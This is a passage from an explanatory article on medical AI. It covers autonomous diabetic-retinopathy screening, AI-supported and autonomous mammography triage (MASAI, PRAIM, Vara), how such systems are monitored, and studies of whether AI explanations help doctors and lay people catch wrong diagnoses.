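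Suppose 100 people in a town have the disease. If half of them see an ophthalmologist, who finds 73% of cases, about 37 people get a diagnosis. A program that tested all 100 at their ordinary clinic would flag about 87, but those people must still see a specialist. If only half of them go, about 44 get treatment. Most of the gain from automatic screening is lost unless the clinic also helps people keep the specialist appointment.

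When no specialist looks at the images, signs of other diseases can also be missed. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the program cleared six of them. It was built to find diabetic damage, so these results don't count as errors, but a patient told "nothing detected" may not realize that the program didn't check for glaucoma.

### How IDx-DR has done since

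An almost identical version of the program had a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory, ten percentage points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues say this is partly because the laboratory experts graded the same limited pictures as the program, so neither had information about what lay outside them.

In a later Dutch study, the program's sensitivity depended heavily on the grading standard. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that it was 91% when specialists graded by one European scale and 68% when they graded the same patients by an international one. For disease that threatened sight, it was only 62–64%, far below the American result. This is more worrying than a low figure for mild disease because a year's wait is most dangerous for patients whose sight is threatened.

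The program is now called LumineticsCore, according to *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*. Its manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it and, unusually, accepts legal liability for its results by contract (*Artificial intelligence in retinal care*). The FDA has also authorised EyeArt, a competitor that works without a human reader. *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease* gives EyeArt's sensitivity as 96% and specificity as 88%.

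### MASAI replaced one of two radiologists

Breast screening programmes in Europe normally have two radiologists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray), so taking a doctor away removes a check that women already have. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German data from 2011 to 2016 in which double reading found only about 70% of cancers.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace one of the two readers for most women. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. In the AI group, the program Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots. Radiologists were supposed to switch these marks on only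 after reading the image themselves.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported that radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the group screened with AI (61,248) than in the group screened without it (109,692). The radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, and the number of false alarms was almost the same (772 and 765).

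Finding more cancers doesn't prove that screening has improved, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. These include tumours that radiologists missed and tumours that grew after the screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in the *Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

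| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers, and they ruled out any increase above 18%. The method is therefore unlikely to be much worse by this measure, but the results don't show whether it is better.

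The higher sensitivity has stronger statistical support but is harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, which was 338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared between rounds. Standard screening might have found many of the other extra cancers at the next round, and some might never have caused illness. Reassuringly, the extra cancers included more aggressive types, and there was no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer (abnormal cells that have not spread).

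A radiologist still read every image in MASAI, and radiologists often disagreed with the program. The program flagged about 1% of mammograms as extremely suspicious, and radiologists were told to call these women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They called back only 39%. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists should keep the final decision, since calling back everyone flagged would have meant many more false alarms.

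MASAI therefore supports replacing the second reader for most women when a program also helps the first reader. It can't separate the effects of those two changes, and it didn't test what happens without the first reader. All the images came from one make of machine, and the radiologists were mostly experienced. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already started using AI-supported screening.

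### Vara's permission to clear mammograms alone

On 2 September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced that it had European certification for software that can report a mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. Vara calls this autonomous triage and says its software is the first breast AI certified for it anywhere. At least one radiologist still reads every mammogram that the software doesn't clear. The certification covers organised screening and excludes patients who see a doctor because of symptoms. Whether a screening programme may use the software this way still depends on each country's guidelines.

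Software of this kind clears examinations that score below a set threshold. Vara's scores each one from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious). A higher threshold clears more women and saves more work, but misses more cancers. *Screening Mammography and Artificial Intelligence* cites systems that correctly cleared from 17% to 91% of normal mammograms, so it is hard to judge how much risk a programme has accepted from the term "AI triage" alone. Vara's announcement doesn't give the certified version's threshold or the share of women it would clear.

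Vara attributes the certification largely to a monitoring system called ATMON. The company says ATMON sets and monitors the threshold at each site, and tracks changes in equipment, daily performance, recalls and cancer detection. If any of these moves outside set limits, radiologists there go back to reading every image.

The comparison makes the safeguard look stronger than it is, because a pilot who takes over can still save that flight. Radiologists who take over on Thursday can't help a woman whom the software wrongly cleared on Monday unless they also reread Monday's images. The images are stored, so a programme could require this, but Vara doesn't mention it. Vara also gives no figures for how quickly ATMON detects a fault.

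These are Vara's claims about its own product. A certification body reviewed the software, but The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that Vara hasn't named that body. The article also found that Vara's documents give its share of German screening as "more than 50%" in one place and "more than 60%" in another.

### What PRAIM measured

Vara cites the German PRAIM study as an important part of its evidence. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and one of its lead authors co-founded Vara.

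The software labelled the least suspicious examinations "normal", using a threshold meant to cover about 60% of women. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these to be clear, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject the alert.

Radiologists using the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women. These figures rely on a large statistical correction, because radiologists chose when to use the software. Some read the "normal" examinations with it, then switched to their usual program for the harder ones. Before correction, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0.

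In PRAIM, two radiologists were responsible for every examination, including those the AI labelled normal, so the study didn't test autonomous triage. The number of cancers they found among the examinations labelled normal is the best available estimate of how many would be missed if no radiologist read them.

The software labelled 262,055 examinations normal, and radiologists found cancer in 45 of them, or about one in 5,800. They also called back 3,022 women who did not have cancer, which is 67 false alarms for each cancer found. Two radiologists read each examination. If each spent 39 seconds on it, the average with the software, that would come to about 126 hours of reading for each cancer found.

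Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read those examinations. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, instead of 17.6% higher, and the number of women called back would have been 15% lower. This assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations as they did before. In practice, they might become more tired, or more suspicious because they knew the software had already removed the easy cases.

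The comparison can also mislead, because the gain comes from the safety net, while the loss would come from leaving examinations labelled normal unread. In the AI group, the safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and radiologists found 20 cancers in examinations labelled normal. A programme could use the safety net, still have people read every examination, and find both sets of cancers. The extra cancers found are a good reason to use AI, but the only reasons to remove the reader are the time saved and the false alarms avoided.

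The study also hadn't yet followed the women long enough to count the cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. Without that count, it can't show what share of the software's wrong "normal" labels the radiologists caught.

Norwegian data give a rough idea of how often radiologists catch cancers that AI ranks as low-risk. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* applied an AI system to old examinations, including 1,254 from women with breast cancer. It gave 135 of these a score of 7 or less. Two radiologists working without AI had found 26 of those cancers at screening, about a fifth, and the other 109 appeared later as interval cancers. Some of the 109 were probably invisible or not yet there at screening, so the catch rate for visible tumours must be higher. Even if radiologists read every low-score image, though, most of these women would still get a wrong all-clear.

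### How many women to clear automatically

An invented example shows how the choice of threshold changes the balance between hours saved and cancers missed. Suppose 100,000 women attend screening, two radiologists would normally read each examination, and each radiologist reads 50 an hour. The third column counts only cancers the radiologists would have found. The last column gives the extra hours saved per extra cancer missed for each increase in the share of women cleared.

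| Share cleared | Readings saved | Cancers missed | Extra hours saved per extra cancer missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60,000 | 3 | 400 |
| 60% | 120,000 | 10 | 171 |
| 80% | 160,000 | 25 | 53 |
| 90% | 180,000 | 80 | 7 |

As the threshold rises, the number of missed cancers increases slowly at first, because very few women with the lowest scores have cancer, and then quickly once the threshold reaches the suspicious examinations. The early results of MASAI follow the same pattern. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report 6 cancers among 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, and 30 among 6,351 women with scores of 8 or 9.

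The last step, from clearing 80% of women to clearing 90%, is much worse than the average. It saves only 400 hours and misses another 55 cancers, about one for every seven hours saved, and it is hard to imagine a better use of a radiologist's day than finding one of them. Overall, clearing 90% of women saves 3,600 hours and misses 80 cancers, or one for every 45 hours, which a programme short of staff might find acceptable. At the other end of the table, the 400 hours saved could go to many biopsies or examinations of women with symptoms, which would probably find more than one cancer.

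The programme could also keep one reader. If a single radiologist would find 8 of the 10 cancers at the 60% threshold, the programme would save 60,000 readings and miss 2 cancers by removing the second reader. If it then removed the remaining reader, it would save another 60,000 readings but miss the other 8 cancers, four times as many. Evidence that one reader is enough, such as MASAI's, therefore doesn't show that none is needed.

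### Rare misses across a whole country

Vara says that programmes use its software for more than 250,000 screenings a month, or 3 million a year. If all these programmes cleared women automatically and PRAIM's figures held, about 290 women a year would be cleared despite having a cancer that a radiologist would have found. Their cancers would go undetected until the next screening round or until they noticed a lump, and cancers found between rounds generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening.

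The same calculation gives roughly 20,000 fewer women called back because of a false alarm. A false alarm usually does much less harm than a late diagnosis, so a programme would have to decide whether sparing 67 women a false alarm and saving 126 hours of reading is worth one late diagnosis. Reasonable people could disagree, and the decision should depend on how long women are waiting for the radiologists' other work.

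A trial like MASAI is too small to reliably detect the expected loss from removing the reader, about 10 cancers per 100,000 women, by counting interval cancers. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, MASAI's results were compatible with anything from 70 fewer to 28 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. A trial would need roughly 2.5 million women in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 10. It makes more sense to have radiologists read the low-score examinations for a while and count the cancers they find, as PRAIM did.

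Those readers must not be able to see the label. In PRAIM, radiologists found cancer in one in 7,700 "normal" examinations in the AI group and one in 4,300 in the control group. The difference could be due to chance or to which examinations they chose to read with the software. But the word "normal" may also have made them look less carefully, and the study would then underestimate how many cancers an attentive reader would find.

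A radiologist may also know things that the image doesn't show. In the early MASAI results, 114 of the 440 women called back with scores of 1 to 9 had reported a symptom such as a lump. Software that analyses only the mammogram would have no basis for calling them back. A screening programme that clears images automatically would need to ask every woman about symptoms and send those who report any to a doctor, whatever their score.

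### What monitoring can detect

Software that worked well in a study may do worse later because the images or the software have changed. Researchers ran Google's mammography system at 12 sites in England's National Health Service, without letting it affect patients' care, and found that it needed a new threshold. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the live images differed from those used to set the original threshold. Software updates can also shift scores. In a Norwegian comparison, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the older version gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, and the newer version to 93.5%. The newer version did better, but a programme that kept its old threshold after the update would no longer know how many cancers scored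 below it.

Monitoring can catch sudden changes of this kind. Suppose a site screens 400 women a week and the software normally clears 240. If a new X-ray machine makes images look smoother and the software clears 280, the change is too large to be chance, and the site can go back to having doctors read every image within days.

A slow rise in missed cancers is much harder to see. A site that screens 20,000 women a year might find about 120 cancers, and chance alone can change that number by 10 or 20 from year to year. If the software's misses rose from 2 a year to 8, the total would fall by 6, which is too small a drop to distinguish from chance. Reading a random 5% of the cleared examinations wouldn't help a single site much either, because that sample would contain a missed cancer only about once in ten years.

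Pooling the random samples nationally would work better, since 5% of the examinations cleared in 3 million screenings a year would contain about 15 findable cancers. So would keeping a large archive of mammograms from women known to have had cancer and running every new version of the software on it. Lång and colleagues are storing MASAI's images for this purpose. The archive takes up almost none of the radiologists' time, but it has to include images from new machines to show whether the software still works on them.

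### Women and patients missing from the data

The IDx-DR trial found no significant difference in accuracy by race or ethnicity, but only 12 of the people it analysed were Asian. If they had the disease at the average rate, about three of them had it, and the program's sensitivity for Asian patients was measured on only those three. By the 3/*n* rule, we can conclude almost nothing about that sensitivity even if the program was correct for all three.

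MASAI didn't record ethnicity, because Swedish clinics don't routinely collect it. The study of Google's system found no systematic differences between demographic groups among 115,973 English mammograms, which is encouraging but isn't evidence about Transpara or Vara. PRAIM found that detection improved with AI for both younger and older women, and for both dense and less dense breasts, but those results are for AI and radiologists working together. Only 45 cancers provide evidence about AI working without radiologists, which is too few to compare groups.

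The missing group may also be a type of tumour. In MASAI, radiologists found 31 invasive lobular cancers with AI and 40 without it. This was the only main tumour type for which the AI group had the lower number. Lobular cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram. The difference could be due to chance, but a programme that removes the human reader should check whether these cancers are over-represented among the examinations it clears.

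If a group is too small to test the software on, the programme can have a radiologist keep reading that group's images, which requires few readings. This would be sensible for women whose breasts have been altered by surgery, for example, until someone has shown that the software works for them.

### Testing in place of an explanation

Nobody receives an explanation when the software clears an examination, and it is unclear who should. The woman being screened can't read a mammogram, and a radiologist who had to study an explanation would save no time. IDx-DR has separate detectors for bleeding, fatty deposits and other signs of retinopathy, but the nurse who operates it can't recognise these signs, so a list of the ones it didn't find would not help.

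Testing on large numbers of people and monitoring afterwards take the place of that explanation. They can show that about one cleared examination in 5,800 contains a cancer that a radiologist would have found, but they can't identify which one. Shah argues that a good record can stand in for an explanation, and this is convincing as long as the record comes from the same task. IDx-DR's trial met that condition because it tested the program working alone, but the largest published study for Vara's autonomous triage tested a different task.

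An explanation is still useful after the software misses a cancer. If a woman whom the software cleared develops cancer a year later, a radiologist can look at the old image and see whether the tumour was visible. If it was, the developers need to find out why the software gave the image a low score, because the same fault may affect other women whose images nobody has read.

For the examinations that people still read, PRAIM's safety-net alerts came closer to an explanation because they marked the suspicious area. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts. They accepted 1,077, which led to the 204 cancer diagnoses, and rejected the other 1,156. Eisemann and colleagues don't yet know how many of the women whose alerts were rejected had cancer, so it isn't clear whether the radiologists were rejecting false alarms or correct warnings.

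## Do explanations help people catch a wrong diagnosis?

A radiologist can check a marked spot on a mammogram by looking at it. Many medical explanations are harder to check, and one that makes a wrong diagnosis more convincing could make people less likely to catch the error. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with lay people and doctors in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

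In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at photographs of moles and decided whether each was a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. Each person judged 12 photographs from a set that was half melanomas and half nevi. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about 10 of each person's 12 and wrong about 2.

The second experiment gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task. They saw photographs of many different skin diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. As they typed, the text box suggested matching names from a list of 445 diseases. The AI was correct about 79% of the time.

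Everyone answered both with and without the AI's help. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions. One showed only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The other three also showed a heat map, a set of similar images, or a short text written by a language model.

### How programs produce each explanation

Heat maps are the most common kind of explanation in this field. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found 26 papers on explanations for skin cancer tools. Seventeen of them used visual explanations, most often heat maps made with Grad-CAM, which Xu and colleagues also used.

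An image network turns a photograph into a coarse grid and records which patterns it detects in each square. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for "melanoma" would change if each pattern were slightly stronger. It weights the patterns by those amounts, adds them up in each square, and gives the squares with the highest totals the warmest colours. A typical network reduces a photograph 224 pixels wide to a 7 by 7 grid, so one square may cover much of a small mole.

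A heat map can show that the network responded to the wrong thing, such as a ruler beside the mole. But, as Rudin pointed out, it doesn't show how the network used the highlighted area. Even if the map highlights the mole's border, the network may have misclassified a harmless irregular border as cancerous.

Heat maps themselves can also be poor. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* warns that some change substantially after small changes to the image. *Deep Learning Image Processing Models in Dermatopathology* gives the example of a melanoma slide on which the map highlights inflammation or neighbouring tissue instead of the abnormal cells. A doctor who sees this can't tell whether the diagnosis is wrong or only the map.

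Feature weights are more useful when the data are measurements. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Models for Estimating Breslow Thickness from Dermoscopic Images* names LIME as a major method for explaining single predictions. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one patient's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. For a patient with a 30% predicted risk of pneumonia, it might show that a fever added 12 percentage points and a normal white cell count subtracted 5.

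A doctor who knows that the patient has no fever would then realize that someone had entered the wrong temperature. But the weights come from the simple sum, which may fit the model badly for this patient. If fever and a fast heart rate usually occur together, the method may also attribute the effect of one to the other. The list of weights also leaves out any symptom that nobody entered.

To find similar cases, a program converts each image into a list of numbers and looks for past images with the closest lists. Xu and colleagues showed people three of these images, including one from a patient with a different skin tone. If the program predicts melanoma and the retrieved melanomas look nothing like the patient's mole, the person has reason to doubt the prediction. However, all three images had the same label as the prediction, so a wrong prediction of melanoma came with three real melanomas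 and no nevi (benign moles), even if some were just as similar.

A fairer display would include the closest cases with the opposite label. *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (Metta, Beretta and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar display of artificial images, some that the AI assigned to the predicted condition and some that it did not. In the paper's survey, the explanations increased people's trust in the system, which is useful only when the system is right.

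The text came from GPT-4V, a language model that can read images. GPT-4V was given the photograph and the other AI's diagnosis, and was told only to list the reasons for that diagnosis. It had no access to the other model's calculation, so its text was a justification of the diagnosis, not an account of how the other AI had reached it.

Such a text can expose an error if it mentions a sign that plainly isn't in the photograph, but this rarely happened. More often, GPT-4V listed signs that were ambiguous or only partly present. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual nevus for a melanoma, and the text cited the mole's asymmetry, which is a standard warning sign but also occurs in some harmless moles. Like the comparison of travel times that favours the route over a collapsed bridge, the text gave a reasonable argument for bad advice, and the prompt did not allow for evidence against it.

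### Lay people followed the text when it was wrong

With the AI's help, lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points for each version.

| Shown to the person | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
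| With language model's text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

All three explanations increased the losses in the second column, whereas an explanation that helped people find errors would have reduced them. The text explanation increased them most. It still produced the best overall result because the AI was right about five images in six. If the AI had been right about only half, and people had reacted the same way, the text would have lowered their accuracy by about 4 points.

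Chance could explain the differences between versions within any one column. There is stronger evidence that the gap between the first two columns was wider with the text than with the prediction alone (*p* = 0.035). The text seems to have made people follow the AI more, without making them better at deciding when to follow it.

There were only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong prediction chose the correct one. Accuracy on the images the AI got wrong is therefore the same as the catch rate. If people would have judged about 70% of those images correctly on their own, as they did overall, the catch rate was about 55% with the prediction alone and 49% with the text. The true rates could be lower if those images were also hard for people.

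The overall gain also looks less impressive given the severity of the different errors. Accuracy rose by 11 points on harmless moles but by only half a point on melanomas, an increase that could easily be chance. The AI therefore helped people avoid false alarms, but there is no clear evidence that it reduced missed cancers, the more dangerous mistake.

Xu and colleagues also looked at "deferential" participants, who were never right when the AI was wrong. Before seeing the AI's advice, these people were right 65.8% of the time, compared with 72.5% for everyone else. The researchers conclude that those who most need help are the easiest to mislead. That is plausible, but part of the difference comes from how the group was defined. The AI was wrong on only two of the cases each person saw, and someone who is bad at judging moles is more likely to get both wrong, with or without the AI.

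### Doctors had less accuracy to lose

Without AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The AI's help raised this to 33%. The share of cases in which at least one of their three diagnoses was right rose from 16.1% to about 60%.

Doctors gained the most from the prediction alone (25.8 points) and the least from the text (17.7 points). Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best without an explanation, but this difference was also small enough to be due to chance.

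When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw. Zewe and Columbia DBMI both describe this as resilience to the AI's mistakes. Another possible reason is that the doctors' accuracy on these cases was already low. If they would have diagnosed only about one in nine of these cases correctly on their own, following the AI every time could have lowered their accuracy by only about 11 percentage points, compared with roughly 70 for lay people.

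The measure also misses some of the AI's influence. If a patient has Lyme disease, the doctor thinks the rash is psoriasis and the AI suggests eczema, the doctor is wrong whether or not they switch to eczema. The doctors' steady accuracy therefore doesn't show how often they recognised that the AI was wrong.

A comparison with 320 medical students is more convincing, because they did the same task as the doctors. The students relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Experience therefore seems to protect people somewhat, though how much is unclear.

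Experience may help people catch a wrong diagnosis by making the explanation easier to check. A dermatologist who reads that a mole is uneven can compare it with the many uneven moles they have seen that turned out to be harmless. Someone without that experience can rely only on the text. Xu told Columbia DBMI that for less experienced users, the explanation itself may become part of the evidence. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer.

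The text did have one benefit for doctors, whose confidence matched their accuracy better with it (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08). A doctor who can tell which diagnoses are unreliable knows when to refer a patient to a specialist. But when the AI was wrong, the text made lay people's confidence a worse guide to whether they were right.

Some participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and others saw the AI's first. Among doctors who received the text, seeing the AI's answer first raised the share who were fully deferential by 19 percentage points. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders, but Xu and colleagues still recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. This seems sensible, since a doctor who has already settled on a different diagnosis has a reason to question the AI.

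The study is a limited guide to real clinics. The doctors saw a photograph but couldn't examine the patient or ask about symptoms. The researchers collected the answers in 2024, and newer language models write better explanations. These could make a wrong diagnosis even more convincing, unless the model is also allowed to flag the diagnosis as wrong.

### An earlier test with biased predictions

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023) tested whether heat maps would help clinicians notice a faulty model. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states.

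The clinicians reviewed the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with sudden breathing failure. They then judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Each clinician assessed two cases without AI, three with a normal model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also received heat maps with the predictions.

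On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The normal model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them.

The heat maps therefore recovered about 2 of the 11 lost points. Even that could be chance, because the data are compatible with anything from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2. Explanations of this kind might help a little, but the experiment makes it unlikely that they would recover most of the lost points.

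The heat maps did contain evidence of the fault. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the maps showed that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who saw a bright patch over a bone had a reason to distrust the prediction, but they also had to recognize the patch as a sign of a faulty model, rather than of a blurry map or a disease they had overlooked.

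### Later experiments show small gains at best

Later studies have generally found that explanations add little to a prediction, although one found a modest benefit. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda et al., 2024) tested explanations designed around the features that dermatologists look for, with 116 clinicians taking part. The explanations increased the clinicians' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses, but did not make those diagnoses more accurate.

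The follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, had a better result. Its 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone and 82.7% when they also saw an explanation. With the explanation, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The average doesn't show whether they caught more of the AI's errors or accepted more of its correct answers. In Xu and colleagues' first experiment, lay people's average rose even though they caught fewer errors.

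*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a heat map brought it to 88.5%, but that improvement wasn't statistically significant. Only eight studies in the review, about 16% of those assessed, were rated as having a low risk of bias.

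Some studies can't show whether explanations help people catch a wrong diagnosis, because the AI never made a mistake. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so anything that persuaded people to follow it would have raised their accuracy.

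### How an explanation exposed a dangerous rule

Explanations can be much more useful to developers who inspect a model before anyone relies on it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the standard example, a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated them more aggressively, usually in intensive care.

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But another program, which learned readable rules from the same records, produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

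The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern and decided it was too risky to use on patients. They could have corrected its predictions for asthma, but they were more worried that it might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had found.

Caruana and colleagues later built a model for the same task that people could inspect completely. Each factor, such as age or a blood measurement, has a graph showing how much each of its values raises or lowers the predicted risk. The model adds up these amounts, along with amounts for some pairs of factors. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did a history of chest pain, perhaps because those patients also got faster care. A doctor who saw this could have the amount for asthma changed before any hospital used the model.

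Testing the model on past patients would not have revealed the problem. Suppose that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they receive intensive care, and 15% would die without it (both figures are invented). A model that predicts 5% matches the records. If a hospital then treats 1,000 of these patients at home because of that prediction, 100 more of them die, because the prediction was accurate only for patients who received intensive care.

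A doctor at the bedside is much less likely to notice such a rule, because the doctor sees one patient and one score, perhaps with asthma as one of ten factors, and has a few minutes to decide. Even if doctors noticed the problem half the time, 500 of the 1,000 patients would still be sent home. The developers have weeks to study the whole model, and one correction protects all 1,000. Correcting a map has the same advantage over relying on each driver to see the gap.

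Post-hoc explanations can also help with this kind of inspection. A single heat map with a bright patch over a bone is ambiguous, but if developers find the same patch in most of 500 maps from patients over 80, they have good evidence that the model is using bone density. They can then test this, for example by hiding the bones in the images and checking whether the predictions change. Developers can learn from the overall pattern even if some maps are unreliable, but a doctor has only the patient's map.

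### Must medical AI be explainable?

Some people hold that decisions with severe consequences require an explanation, however well the system performs in tests, partly because patients are owed reasons for what happens to them. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure defends this view in *AI, Explainability and Public Reason* (2021). Critics often object that human minds are also black boxes. Maclure replies that institutions compensate for this by requiring people to justify their decisions in terms that others can challenge. For example, a patient can ask why a surgeon wants to operate and take the answer to another surgeon, who would have no reasoning to dispute if a program had given only a score.

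The European Commission's expert group on AI was more flexible in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). It said the need for an explanation depends on the context and on how severe the consequences of a wrong output would be, and it contrasted shopping recommendations with parole decisions. When a black box can't be explained, the group suggested other measures, such as audits, traceable records and openness about what the system can do. The guidelines were voluntary, unlike the legal duties that followed.

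Rudin's argument that interpretable models often lose little accuracy also supports this side. The second pneumonia model, for example, was about as accurate as methods that are much harder to read. But it used measurements from patients' records, and her argument is weaker for photographs and scans.

On the other side, Alex London makes an argument like Shah's in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), citing aspirin and lithium as drugs that doctors prescribed without knowing how they worked. He adds that convincing theories about disease have led doctors to use treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London therefore thinks careful testing is a better guide than a plausible explanation, and that insisting on explanations could lead to deaths if it meant using a less accurate system.

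The harm from lower accuracy depends on how many of the program's misses doctors catch. Suppose an opaque program misses 10 of 100 cancers and an interpretable one misses 15. If doctors catch 3 of the opaque program's 10 misses, 7 patients go undiagnosed. To do as well with the interpretable program, doctors would have to catch 8 of its 15 misses, so seeing the calculation would have to raise the share they catch from 30% to 53%.

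In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021), Babic and colleagues criticise post-hoc explanations, which come from a second algorithm fitted to the outputs of a black box. They argue that these explanations make doctors feel they understand the black box without showing them how it actually reached its outputs. They want regulators to focus on whether a system is safe and effective, including through clinical trials. GPT-4V's texts are an extreme case of what they criticise, since GPT-4V had no information about the other model except its answer.

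The asthma rule is the best reply to London and Babic, because the model that contained it did well on past patients. London and Babic could answer that the hospital should have tested the model the way it planned to use it. A trial in which doctors acted on the scores might well have exposed the rule, but only after some patients with asthma had gone without intensive care. Reading the graphs first would have revealed the rule without putting anyone at risk. Babic and colleagues' criticism doesn't apply to those graphs, because they show exactly how the model calculates its scores.

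Those who favour testing can reasonably reply that an explanation meant to help clinicians find errors should lead them to catch more, and neither Jabbour's nor Xu's experiment showed that it did. A doctor can also give a patient reasons without a heat map, by describing what the scan and other tests showed and saying how often the program is wrong. A second doctor can then challenge those reasons, provided the first has examined the evidence and isn't just repeating the program's answer.

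This evidence makes a much stronger case for requiring developers to inspect a high-risk model before hospitals use it than for attaching an explanation to every result. If an interpretable model is equally accurate, a hospital should prefer it because it is far easier to inspect. A company that claims its explanations help doctors catch errors should have to show this by testing them with the intended users on outputs known to be wrong.

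Such a test is feasible but has to be fairly large. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 30% to 40%, researchers would need doctors to judge about 350 wrong outputs with the explanation and another 350 without it. If only one output in six were wrong, as in the mole experiment, the doctors would have to make about 4,200 judgements in total. Researchers could save time by raising the share of wrong outputs, but doctors who notice that the AI is often wrong would probably become more suspicious than they are in an ordinary clinic.

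## Doctors who check a language model's diagnosis

Experiments with photographs or written cases can show whether a doctor reaches the right diagnosis, but not whether a patient recovers. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) measured both the quality of diagnoses and what happened to patients at 16 clinics in Kenya.

### The trial in Kenya

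Penda Health runs the clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients usually see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma who often has no senior colleague to consult. The trial tested AI Consult, a program that uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during the visit. It shows a green signal if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one. The officer can accept, change or ignore its advice. This reverses the usual order, because the program checks the officer's work first and the officer then decides whether its warning is right.

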